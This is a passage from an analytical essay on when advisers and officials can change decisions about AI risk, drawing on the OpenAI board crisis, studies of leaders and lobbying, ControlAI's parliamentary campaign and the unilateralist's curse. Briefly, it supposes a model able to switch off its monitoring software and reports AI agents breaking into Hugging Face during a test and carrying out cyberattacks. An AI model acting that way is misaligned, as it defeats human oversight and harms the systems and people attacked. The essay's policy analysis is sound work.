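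OpenAI had six directors, and its rules allowed a majority to remove any of them without warning. Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, were on the other side, so any one of the remaining four could have blocked a majority. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

The announcement anticipated a "seamless transition" under Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Murati began working to bring Altman back, and within two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft, a major investor, offered Altman a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow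 him there, and he returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Murati, who had herself complained to the board about Altman, was the first to sign, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever, who had told Altman that he was fired, signed too. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

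The directors did act, so p was fine and the term that failed was s. Its value depends on which decision they were trying to change. If they only wanted a different CEO that evening, they succeeded. But Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reported. That required Altman to stay out and the company to keep working without him. So s was the chance that the vote would pass multiplied by the chance that the result would last. The directors could be sure of the vote, but they seem to have given far less thought to what came after it.

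Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Much less work went into winning over the people who would have to accept his removal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, says the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. Murati said there "wasn't any transition plan" (Observer, 2026, *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI*).

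Murati helped to reverse the decision, so she is not a neutral witness. In court she described Altman as "creating chaos" but said that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also criticised how they had handled the dismissal. During the crisis she was in close contact with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Toner says that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and did not realise that she would determine the outcome. If Toner is right, Murati was the most pivotal person in the affair, although she had no seat on the board.

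If the directors had consulted widely, Altman would probably have found out and organised against them before they could vote. Secrecy reduced that risk, but it made everything that had to follow the vote harder. The directors could at least have agreed with Murati beforehand on what she would tell the staff.

OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, but they could block decisions by threatening to leave together. They still have some of that power. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe a more recent case in which staff made a senior executive give way.

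The directors may have underestimated h as well. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, they could have built the same technology without a non-profit board overseeing them. The value of d is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a different chief executive would have made OpenAI safer. The board did get Altman to give up his seat and accept an investigation, but by March 2024 the investigators had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he was a director again.

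The senator's amendment could fail in the same way. Congress might pass the rule, but the responsible agency might not enforce it, or companies might define "incident" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. An estimate of s therefore has to account for the people who can undo a decision afterwards.

### What use are invented numbers?

All of these numbers are guesses, and multiplying them can compound their errors. If p, s and d are each three times too high, their product is 27 times too high. People who believe in a proposal are also likely to be optimistic about every term. The "30 in a million" figure is too uncertain to treat as a measurement or to use in telling a senator how many lives she will save.

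The estimates are more useful for finding out which guess a ranking depends on. In the original example, the speech has more leverage than the amendment if its s exceeds 0.005, which is 2.5 times the first guess. An adviser could easily be wrong by that much. The speech has more value than the amendment only if its s exceeds 0.05, which is 25 times the first guess, so an error in s is much less likely to change the ranking by value.

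The least certain number, d, doesn't affect either ranking as long as h is zero. Both actions aim at the same law, so d multiplies both sides equally. Someone who thinks the law would reduce the risk by only a hundredth as much should still prefer the amendment to the speech, though they may reasonably decide neither is worth the effort.

Once there is some harm, d matters. With an h of one in a million, the amendment is still worth a net 29 in a million to the adviser. To the sceptic, its benefit is only 0.3 in a million, which is less than the harm. They could therefore disagree about whether to ask even if they agreed about everything that happens in the Senate.

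With h at zero, the senator's adviser would best use a spare day to refine s. Undecided senators' staff may be able to say whether a colleague's speech has ever changed their boss's vote, and the committee's staff will know whether the chair lets amendments like this one through. A day spent refining d would not change either ranking.

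## Whether one person can change the outcome, and whether asking works

The search for high-leverage actions assumes that some decisions would go differently if a particular person acted differently, and that powerful people sometimes do things because someone asked them to. The leverage formula represents these as s and p. If either were close to zero for everybody, choosing requests carefully would be a waste of time. Economists and political scientists have tested both assumptions, though hardly ever on AI.

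### Leaders who died in office

Comparing a country before and after a change of leader proves little about the leader's effect, because the economy affects who stays in power. Presidents tend to lose elections during recessions, and coups are rarer when growth is good. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of those deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 such deaths, 57 of them with usable data.

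For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth always fluctuates, so some change is normal. If leaders also matter, the changes around their deaths should be larger than normal:

J = 1 + T × θ² / σ²

J is the variance of the changes in growth around leaders' deaths divided by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce. T is the number of years on each side of a death, σ is the normal variation in a country's annual growth, and θ is the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. The formula assumes that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31. With T at 5 years and σ at 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. An economy that grew by 3.5 per cent a year instead of 2 per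 cent would be a third larger after twenty years.

On average, growth did not change after a leader died, because some deaths removed good leaders and others bad ones. Chinese growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. When Jones and Olken reran their analysis as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual change in growth, which suggests that the deaths themselves mattered.

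The effect came from autocracies, where θ was 2.1 percentage points. It was strongest under rulers with no parties or legislature to restrain them. The researchers detected no effect in democracies.

The sample included only 22 democratic leaders, too few to rule out a moderate effect, so the result is less discouraging for anyone advising a British minister than it looks. Growth is also a very demanding test because, as Jones and Olken say, a leader might change government policy without changing the whole economy. They cite Christina and David Romer, who found that monetary policy and economic results differed between chairs of the US Federal Reserve. The chair is an official in a democracy who holds one narrow power that few people can overrule. Deciding which AI models a government tests is more like using that power than like changing national growth.

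The deaths in the study also replaced a leader's judgement on every subject at once, while an adviser usually hopes to change one decision. Nor does the study show which leaders matter. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper that tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950, points out that a general finding about leaders is little guide to any particular one. An adviser still has to look at the powers of the person they are advising.

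### Would somebody else have done the same?

One argument against individual influence is that the people who choose leaders choose them for what they will do. In the simplest model of elections, two candidates compete for the voter in the middle, so both promise what that voter wants and it makes no difference who wins. Gautam Mukunda argues in *Indispensable* (2012) that a leader who has passed long, strict screening matters less, because screening removes unusual candidates. By that measure, Donald Trump, who had never held public office before becoming president, should matter more than Andy Burnham, a former cabinet minister and mayor.

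Elections do not make politicians as interchangeable as the simple model predicts. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) compared US House seats that a party had narrowly won with seats it had narrowly lost. The voters in both groups were almost the same, but the winners voted very differently in Congress depending on their party. The comparison does not show whether another member of the same party would have behaved differently.

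Better evidence comes from India, which reserved the leadership of randomly chosen village councils for women. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) that these councils invested more in the things women had asked for, such as drinking water. Because the councils were chosen at random, the difference came from the leaders and not from villages picking leaders who matched the policies they already wanted.

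For executives, the usual objection is competition, since one who slows down alone may soon be running a less important company or no company at all. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a version of this argument on 30 November 2026, when they called for shared safety standards so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips 2026). Executives have an interest in saying they have no choice, since it excuses them from acting alone.

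They still have some freedom to act. On the same day, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. The day after, Amazon released a large new model that anyone can download and modify. Amodei could evidently slow down his own company, at least briefly, but not Amazon. His s is therefore high for changing what Anthropic does this winter and much lower for changing how fast the industry moves.

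Selection and competition probably constrain leaders least on issues that played no part in their selection and don't affect whether they keep their jobs. For example, American voters didn't elect Richard Nixon in 1968 for his views on germ warfare.

### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson was a molecular biologist at Harvard, known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself. In the summer of 1963 he worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons. His hosts told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were far cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, so it had nothing to gain from showing other countries a cheaper way to kill the people of a city.

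He first tried a petition. In 1967 he and his colleagues delivered a letter signed by about 5,000 scientists to President Johnson, asking for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. Johnson did not change the policy.

Meselson's opportunity came when Nixon took office in 1969 and made Henry Kissinger his national security adviser. Kissinger knew Meselson from Harvard and was willing to hear from him. That spring the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the weapons programmes, and Kissinger ordered one. Meselson sent him papers arguing that the United States should give up biological weapons and ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war.

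On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence. He could do this because the president commands the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological warfare but could not overrule him, and he needed neither a new law nor another country's agreement. Ratifying the Geneva Protocol, however, required the Senate's consent. The Senate argued about tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, and did not consent until December 1974. The same scientist had asked Nixon for both actions. The first took less than a year and the second more than five, mainly because the Senate could block the second.

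Nixon might well have made the same decision without Meselson's involvement. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes many other pressures. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. In July 1969 a nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa. Congress was holding hearings, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and Laird wanted to end the programme. Many officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, and Nixon, under attack over Vietnam, stood to benefit from a popular step towards disarmament.

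Meselson's influence is easier to see in the next decision. The November announcement left it unclear whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Some officials wanted to keep any toxins that factories could make chemically. Meselson argued against this exception in a paper for the White House, and in February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins however they were made. Fewer people were trying to influence that decision, so one well-informed person probably had more effect.

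In the formula, Nixon's s was close to 1. The other pressures make p for Meselson's request hard to estimate, and perhaps small for the main decision. The Soviet Union limited d, the reduction in risk. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its own programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Meselson found their story plausible until an investigation he led in the 1990s disproved it. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

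### Experiments on officials

A single success is weak evidence of how often requests work, because historians rarely write about scientists whose requests presidents ignored. In experiments, researchers can also count the requests that fail.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports on experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, which are a cheap way to get more people to pay on time. More than a year later, attending had raised the chance that a mayor's municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. About three in ten municipalities in the control group used them. Many of the invited mayors did not come, so an invitation had a smaller average effect than attending.

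The conditions were about as good as an adviser could hope for. The letters cost little, nobody lobbied against them, the evidence was strong, and a mayor could simply tell the tax office to send them. Even so, for every ten mayors who attended, only about one municipality acted because of the session.

Officials often fail to act even on evidence they asked for. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small improvements to government messages, such as clearer letters. The cities adopted the improved version in only 27 per cent of cases, and strong results made little difference. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted 67 per cent of the improvements to existing messages but 12 per cent of the messages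 created for a trial, apparently because no one's normal job included sending the new ones.

The comparison between cities was not randomised, and new messages may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. It suggests that officials are easier to persuade when a request builds on something they already do. The British government already publishes a National Risk Register, so asking an official to add an entry on losing control of AI should be easier than asking for a new annual report on the subject.

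Before asking, an advocate has to get a meeting. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether being known as a donor helps in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would be told that these people were donors and which would be told only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available 12.5 per cent of the time when the office was told they were donors, compared with 2.4 per cent when it was told only that they were constituents. The study measured access rather than votes, so it does not show that donors get what they ask for.

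Experiments have had mixed results on whether lobbying changes legislators' votes. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) estimated that phone calls from constituents to randomly chosen Michigan legislators raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points. Later, *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer) reported four experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect. Calls about AI regulation would probably have less effect than the Michigan calls did, because AI regulation has wealthy opponents, while few people oppose an anti-bullying bill.

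### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The longest record of requests about AI risk comes from ControlAI, which had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with staff only. ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

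lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that the statement had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Just under half of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. About three staff did most of this work, which comes to around 30 signatures each per year. Supportive constituents also sent their representatives more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures, far fewer per email than per meeting.

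Staffers and MPs who saw an early draft had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is a good reason not to set p too low on an insider's word alone. But the wording helped, because the sentence about extinction only reports that scientists and company leaders have called the risk a global priority. A politician could sign the statement without personally predicting extinction.

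These figures are self-reported, and lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. The 48.5 per cent success rate also leaves out everyone who ignored or declined the invitation. García Martínez describes "reaching out as widely as possible", and the 93 supporters at Westminster are only about 6 per cent of the members of the two Houses. An adviser who has already arranged a meeting can reasonably hope for a success rate near 48.5 per cent, but someone about to send a cold email should expect one closer to 6 per cent, or lower.

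The campaign also had no control group. García Martínez says that support became easier to win after the first 40 or 50 names, as supporters introduced colleagues. She also credits public anger about sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, either of which could have made later lawmakers more willing to lend support regardless of what their colleagues did. ControlAI could have separated these causes with little extra effort by inviting parliamentarians in random order and comparing those it had already contacted with those it had not.

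What followed was mostly parliamentary activity:

- The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence.
- In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it.
- On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).
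- In November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake prepared to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, as Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported.

None of this has changed the law. The government has rejected the idea of a "kill switch", and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged Sobel's bill unlikely to get much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's support. ControlAI has mainly reached people who can raise the subject, rather than the ministers who can decide it. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI.

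### Did the campaign move the prime minister?

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter to Burnham that ControlAI published. They asked him to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government turned down the bill. Eleven weeks later, Burnham made his promise about the G20 agenda and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact".

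The campaigners had asked for a ban on superintelligence, but Burnham's proposed compact is about human control, openness, independent checks and public benefit. He also gave other reasons for acting. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and he had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier. Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

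A prime minister would rather quote his own scientists than a pressure group, so Burnham's explanation does not prove that the letter had no effect. The letter may have made the G20 an obvious place to act once he was worried. Still, the institute's evidence, the attacks and the calls to the companies would probably have led to some kind of announcement anyway. The campaign's p for this decision could be anywhere from almost zero to perhaps one in five, and it would be hard for anyone outside Downing Street to narrow that range.

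### What congressional offices ask for

American advocates report a similar mixture of interest and lack of preparation. The staff Akash met in 2023 wanted draft legislation, while others needed more basic help. García Martínez quotes an advocate writing as Mass_Driver, who in December 2024 met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is.

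In London, one parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what they could do about it, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation. Advocates remember the meetings that went well, and none of these accounts includes the number of offices that didn't ask what they could do. But people on both sides of the Atlantic describe being asked the same question.

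ControlAI has since taken draft legislation to Washington. By May 2026, with the equivalent of just over one full-time employee, it had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months, lgonza reports. Its bill, which it has shared with offices in both parties, would ban superintelligence and leave other AI development alone, Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September go further and would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both bills were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

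### Ranges for p and s

The studies support only rough ranges, and the ones below are judgements that lean on them.

| Request | p | s |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a public statement, asked at a meeting | 0.3 to 0.5 | Below 0.001 |
| Sign a public statement, asked by cold email | Below 0.1 | Below 0.001 |
| Make a cheap, uncontroversial change within one's own powers | 0.05 to 0.15 | Close to 1 |
| Sponsor a bill or amendment | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
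| Make a major, contested decision within one's own powers | Unknown, probably below 0.05 | 0.5 to 1 |

The s for signatures assumes that all 125 together gave Britain a 10 per cent chance of passing a law it would not otherwise have passed, an average of 0.0008 per signature. Early signatures probably contributed more, because they made later ones easier to get.

The upper limit on p for sponsorship also comes from Britain. Roughly 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs, and at most 11 of them, about a quarter, co-sponsored the shutdown amendment. About half of the politicians signed after a meeting, so at most about 12 per cent went from a first meeting to co-sponsorship. Some MPs may never have been asked to co-sponsor, and the rate among those who were asked would then be higher. The range for s is wider because a bill introduced on its own usually dies in committee, while an amendment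 to a must-pass bill has a better chance.

No experiments have tested whether asking changes major decisions, such as whether a visit from Meselson changes what a president decides. Such decisions are worth pursuing mainly because s can be so high, and p varies enormously with timing and who is asking.

These ranges change the example of the senator who can either give a speech or push an amendment on incident reporting. The invented figures for the amendment, a p of 0.15 and an s of 0.2, now look optimistic. If both are 0.05, the amendment's value falls from 30 in a million to 2.5. If the speech does no more than an average signature, its value falls from 1.2 in a million to about 0.5. The amendment is still five times as valuable, so an adviser who can make only one request should ask for the amendment. But the amendment takes ten times as much of the senator's time, so the speech now has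 twice the leverage, and a senator with many other good uses for her time might reasonably choose the speech.

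## Actions that could backfire, and when to act

The estimates for the senator assume that her incident-reporting rule would make a catastrophe less likely. If it would make one more likely, d is negative, and a high s makes matters worse. A president who puts a mistaken idea about AI into effect can do a great deal of damage, while a citizen who posts the same idea online does almost none, because hardly anyone acts on it.

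Choosing actions that are robust or reversible limits the damage if they backfire. A robust action helps, or at least does little harm, under many different views of the risk. People can undo a reversible action, without too much difficulty or expense, before it causes lasting harm. For example, a minister can close a testing programme that turns out to be useless, but nobody can recall a powerful AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

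The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a well-meant decision that he could not take back. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how he noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Britain began a bomb project. The paper probably overstates his role in starting that project, since two other physicists in Britain worked out independently in early 1940 that a bomb was feasible. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the weapon, because he had come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, but the work went on without him.

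### Karnofsky's case for caution

Karnofsky (2021) explained in *How to make the best of the most important century?* why it was hard to tell helpful actions from harmful ones. He described two ways of seeing the problem. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from rushing to build powerful AI, so it makes sense to build trust between the great powers and discourage heavy investment in AI. In the "competition" frame, who builds it first matters most, so it makes sense to help the countries or companies one trusts move faster.

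As in Karnofsky's later list, the choice depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and specialists disagreed about this. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, some put it above 95 per cent, and the rest gave answers spread in between.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition. He thought that people find helping the good side win more exciting than preventing an accident that would hurt everyone, that they are too confident about who the good side is, and that speeding up an AI company pays well. In *Call to Vigilance*, he therefore told readers who were convinced by his arguments not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He advised them to take whatever robustly good actions they could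 find, and otherwise to get into a better position to act later.

In 2023 he applied this reasoning to governments. He was nervous about most of the ways they might get involved, partly because governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and partly because he thought they cared too much about beating other countries. He suggested modest steps they could take: hiring people who understood the risks, funding alignment research, gathering intelligence on AI capabilities abroad and keeping the option to regulate later.

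Some of his premises have held up better than others. Specialists still disagree about alignment, and officials in Washington still think mainly in terms of competition, though the leaders who signed the September appeal do not. The biggest change is in the time available. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of AI transforming the world at somewhat more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about half by 2060. On those odds, an adviser who waited a few years for better evidence probably lost little. If the AI Security Institute is right that AI self-improvement without human involvement is now much closer, an adviser who waits five years may get that evidence after other people have made the important decisions.

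His worry about outdated rules applies more to laws than to executive orders. Presidents can quickly drop their predecessors' policies, as Donald Trump did when he revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. They can also change their own. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary review of new models that gave the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described a "de facto" licensing system. Laws are harder to change because a legislature has to vote again. An official who fears getting stuck with a bad rule can therefore start with an executive order, or give a law an expiry date.

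Karnofsky also treated government restraint as the safer default. That was reasonable when little was happening, but developers now use AI systems to help build the next ones, so a government that leaves developers alone is also taking a risk.

### Choosing what helps on many views

Given this much disagreement, Todd looks for actions that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many perspectives. Among those, he prefers the most neglected relative to their upside, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He would rather not rely on an indefinite international pause, an American sprint to beat China, a single government-backed "Manhattan project" or open-sourcing everything, because each depends on a contested position. His own list includes independent tests of new models, better security at AI companies, and research on how a slowdown would work, so that a plan exists when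 leaders want one. Senators who disagree about a pause can still both vote for security measures that make AI models harder to steal.

The rule may exclude the action that matters most. Suppose a minister can either fund more testing or halt the largest training runs, and does not know how hard alignment is. The numbers below are invented and show how much each action would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in chances per million.

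| | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Fund more testing | 2 | 2 |
| Halt the largest training runs | 30 | −10 |

A minister who follows Todd's rule will fund testing, because it helps in both cases. But if the two cases are equally likely, the halt is worth 10 on average, five times as much as testing. The halt is the better choice whenever the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 30 per cent. The rule makes most sense when the minister has no idea what that chance is, or when nobody could repair the harm in the bad case. Under a strict version of the rule, Richard Nixon could not have given up germ warfare in 1969, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that doing so would leave the country less safe.

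The result also depends on whose views count. Todd looks for agreement among "the people I most respect", so someone who most respects Yann LeCun would end up with a different list. Todd also writes that every intervention "could easily make things worse rather than better", which includes those on his own list.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Some actions need only one willing person. Imagine that five researchers at an AI company each discover a way for a model to switch off the software that monitors it, and any of them could publish it. Publication would help other developers defend themselves, but it would also help attackers. Suppose it would do harm on balance, with a true value of −1. Each researcher honestly estimates the value, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

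The chance that any given researcher makes a large enough mistake is 16 per cent. Call this q, to keep it apart from the p in the leverage formula. With N researchers, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

This is 58 per cent for five researchers and 82 per cent for ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The harm happens because the most optimistic researcher decides for everyone, even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards publishing.

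The same arithmetic applies in reverse to vetoes. If a proposal has a true value of +1 and any of five people can block it, the chance that somebody will is 58 per cent, even if all five want what is best for everyone. With twenty vetoes the chance is 97 per cent, which may partly explain why consensus talks such as those in Geneva produce so little.

The race between frontier developers has the same structure. If each company decides for itself when it is safe to let AI systems build their successors without human help, the company that thinks the danger is smallest will start first. This is a reason not to leave the decision to any single company. California is considering a power to cap such work, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

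Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for people who could each act alone to share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. Another, if they cannot talk, is for each to allow for the possibility of being the most optimistic and require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. If the five researchers published only when their estimates exceeded 1, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 58 to 11 per cent. A discovery worth publishing, with a true value of +1, would still be published 97 per cent of the time.

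They can also let the group decide, perhaps by majority vote, and go along with the result even if they still disagree. In the example, a vote would cut the chance of the harmful publication to 3 per cent. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines.

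Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection themselves, this one from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the war in Vietnam was going, though most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that past experience does not clearly favour conformity, but reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than the ones who did damage. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that admission. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse does not affect everyone who acts alone, because people who know they are fallible act more conservatively.

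Before acting alone, an influential person should ask who else could have done the same thing and why they did not. If others had the same evidence and thought the action harmful, that is a strong reason for caution. Their inaction is a weaker reason if they lacked the evidence or had something to lose. Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic could also have resigned and warned the public, but they had salaries and shares to consider, so their silence does not show that they thought a warning would do harm.

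### Drafting before the window opens

Legislation needs many people to agree, and the moments when they will are rare. The political scientist John Kingdon studied these moments in a 1984 book on the US government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that he found major change happens only when policymakers are paying attention to a problem, have a workable proposal, and have the motive and opportunity to adopt it, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window, and most of these windows close before anyone uses them.

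Attention can arrive suddenly, but a proposal usually takes much longer to develop. Kingdon described a process of "softening", in which officials, academics and interest groups discuss and revise an idea until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to the public and elected politicians. If that takes a year and the policy window lasts three months, anyone who starts drafting when the window opens will finish too late. Kingdon found that advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Having a proposal ready can even help keep the window open, because policymakers are more likely to keep their attention on a problem they know how to solve.

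In California, for example, SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 dropped that requirement, as an analysis for the California State Assembly notes. In September 2026, after AI agents had carried out a series of cyberattacks, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his experts recommended requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Although SB 1047's supporters lost in 2024, they left Newsom an idea that legislators, companies and lawyers had already debated for months.

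A draft also has to cover the crisis that actually happens. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might not apply to the attack that prompted it, which began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. Someone who had checked an early draft against several imagined accidents, including one during a test, could have fixed this gap before July.

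Whether a shocking event creates an opportunity to change policy depends largely on how clear its causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to use it, according to research by Thomas Birkland cited in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026). A proposal that reaches the agenda can still fail once bargaining starts. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction.

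Waiting and acting in ignorance both carry risks. The example of the minister, with its invented numbers, shows how to compare them. With even odds that alignment is hard, halting the training runs now is worth 10. If the minister waits a year, learns for certain whether alignment is hard, and orders the halt only if it is, the value rises to 15. That assumes a halt will still be possible. If the chance of that is only two-thirds, waiting is also worth 10, and if the chance is lower, acting now is better.

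The case for acting early is stronger when the action can be reversed. Suppose the minister can halt the runs now and lift the order after a year if alignment turns out to be easy, which reduces the harm in that case from 10 to 2. Acting now is then worth 14, and waiting is better only if the chance of a later halt is above 93 per cent. In practice, a year of research would not settle whether alignment is easy, so waiting is even less attractive than this estimate suggests.

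Drafting a halt order in advance avoids much of this dilemma. It commits nobody to a halt, makes a later halt more likely to be possible, and leaves time to learn. An official who is unsure whether to stop a training run can still ask lawyers to write the order this month.

### The democratic objection

An adviser who quietly asks a minister to act is trying to change policy for millions of people without consulting them. Nobody elected the adviser, who may also be wrong about what those people want. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar problem with their proposal that the people able to act should vote on whether to do so. If three people can act and two are in favour, but almost all of the millions affected would object, it seems wrong to let only the three vote. They leave open the question of who should vote.

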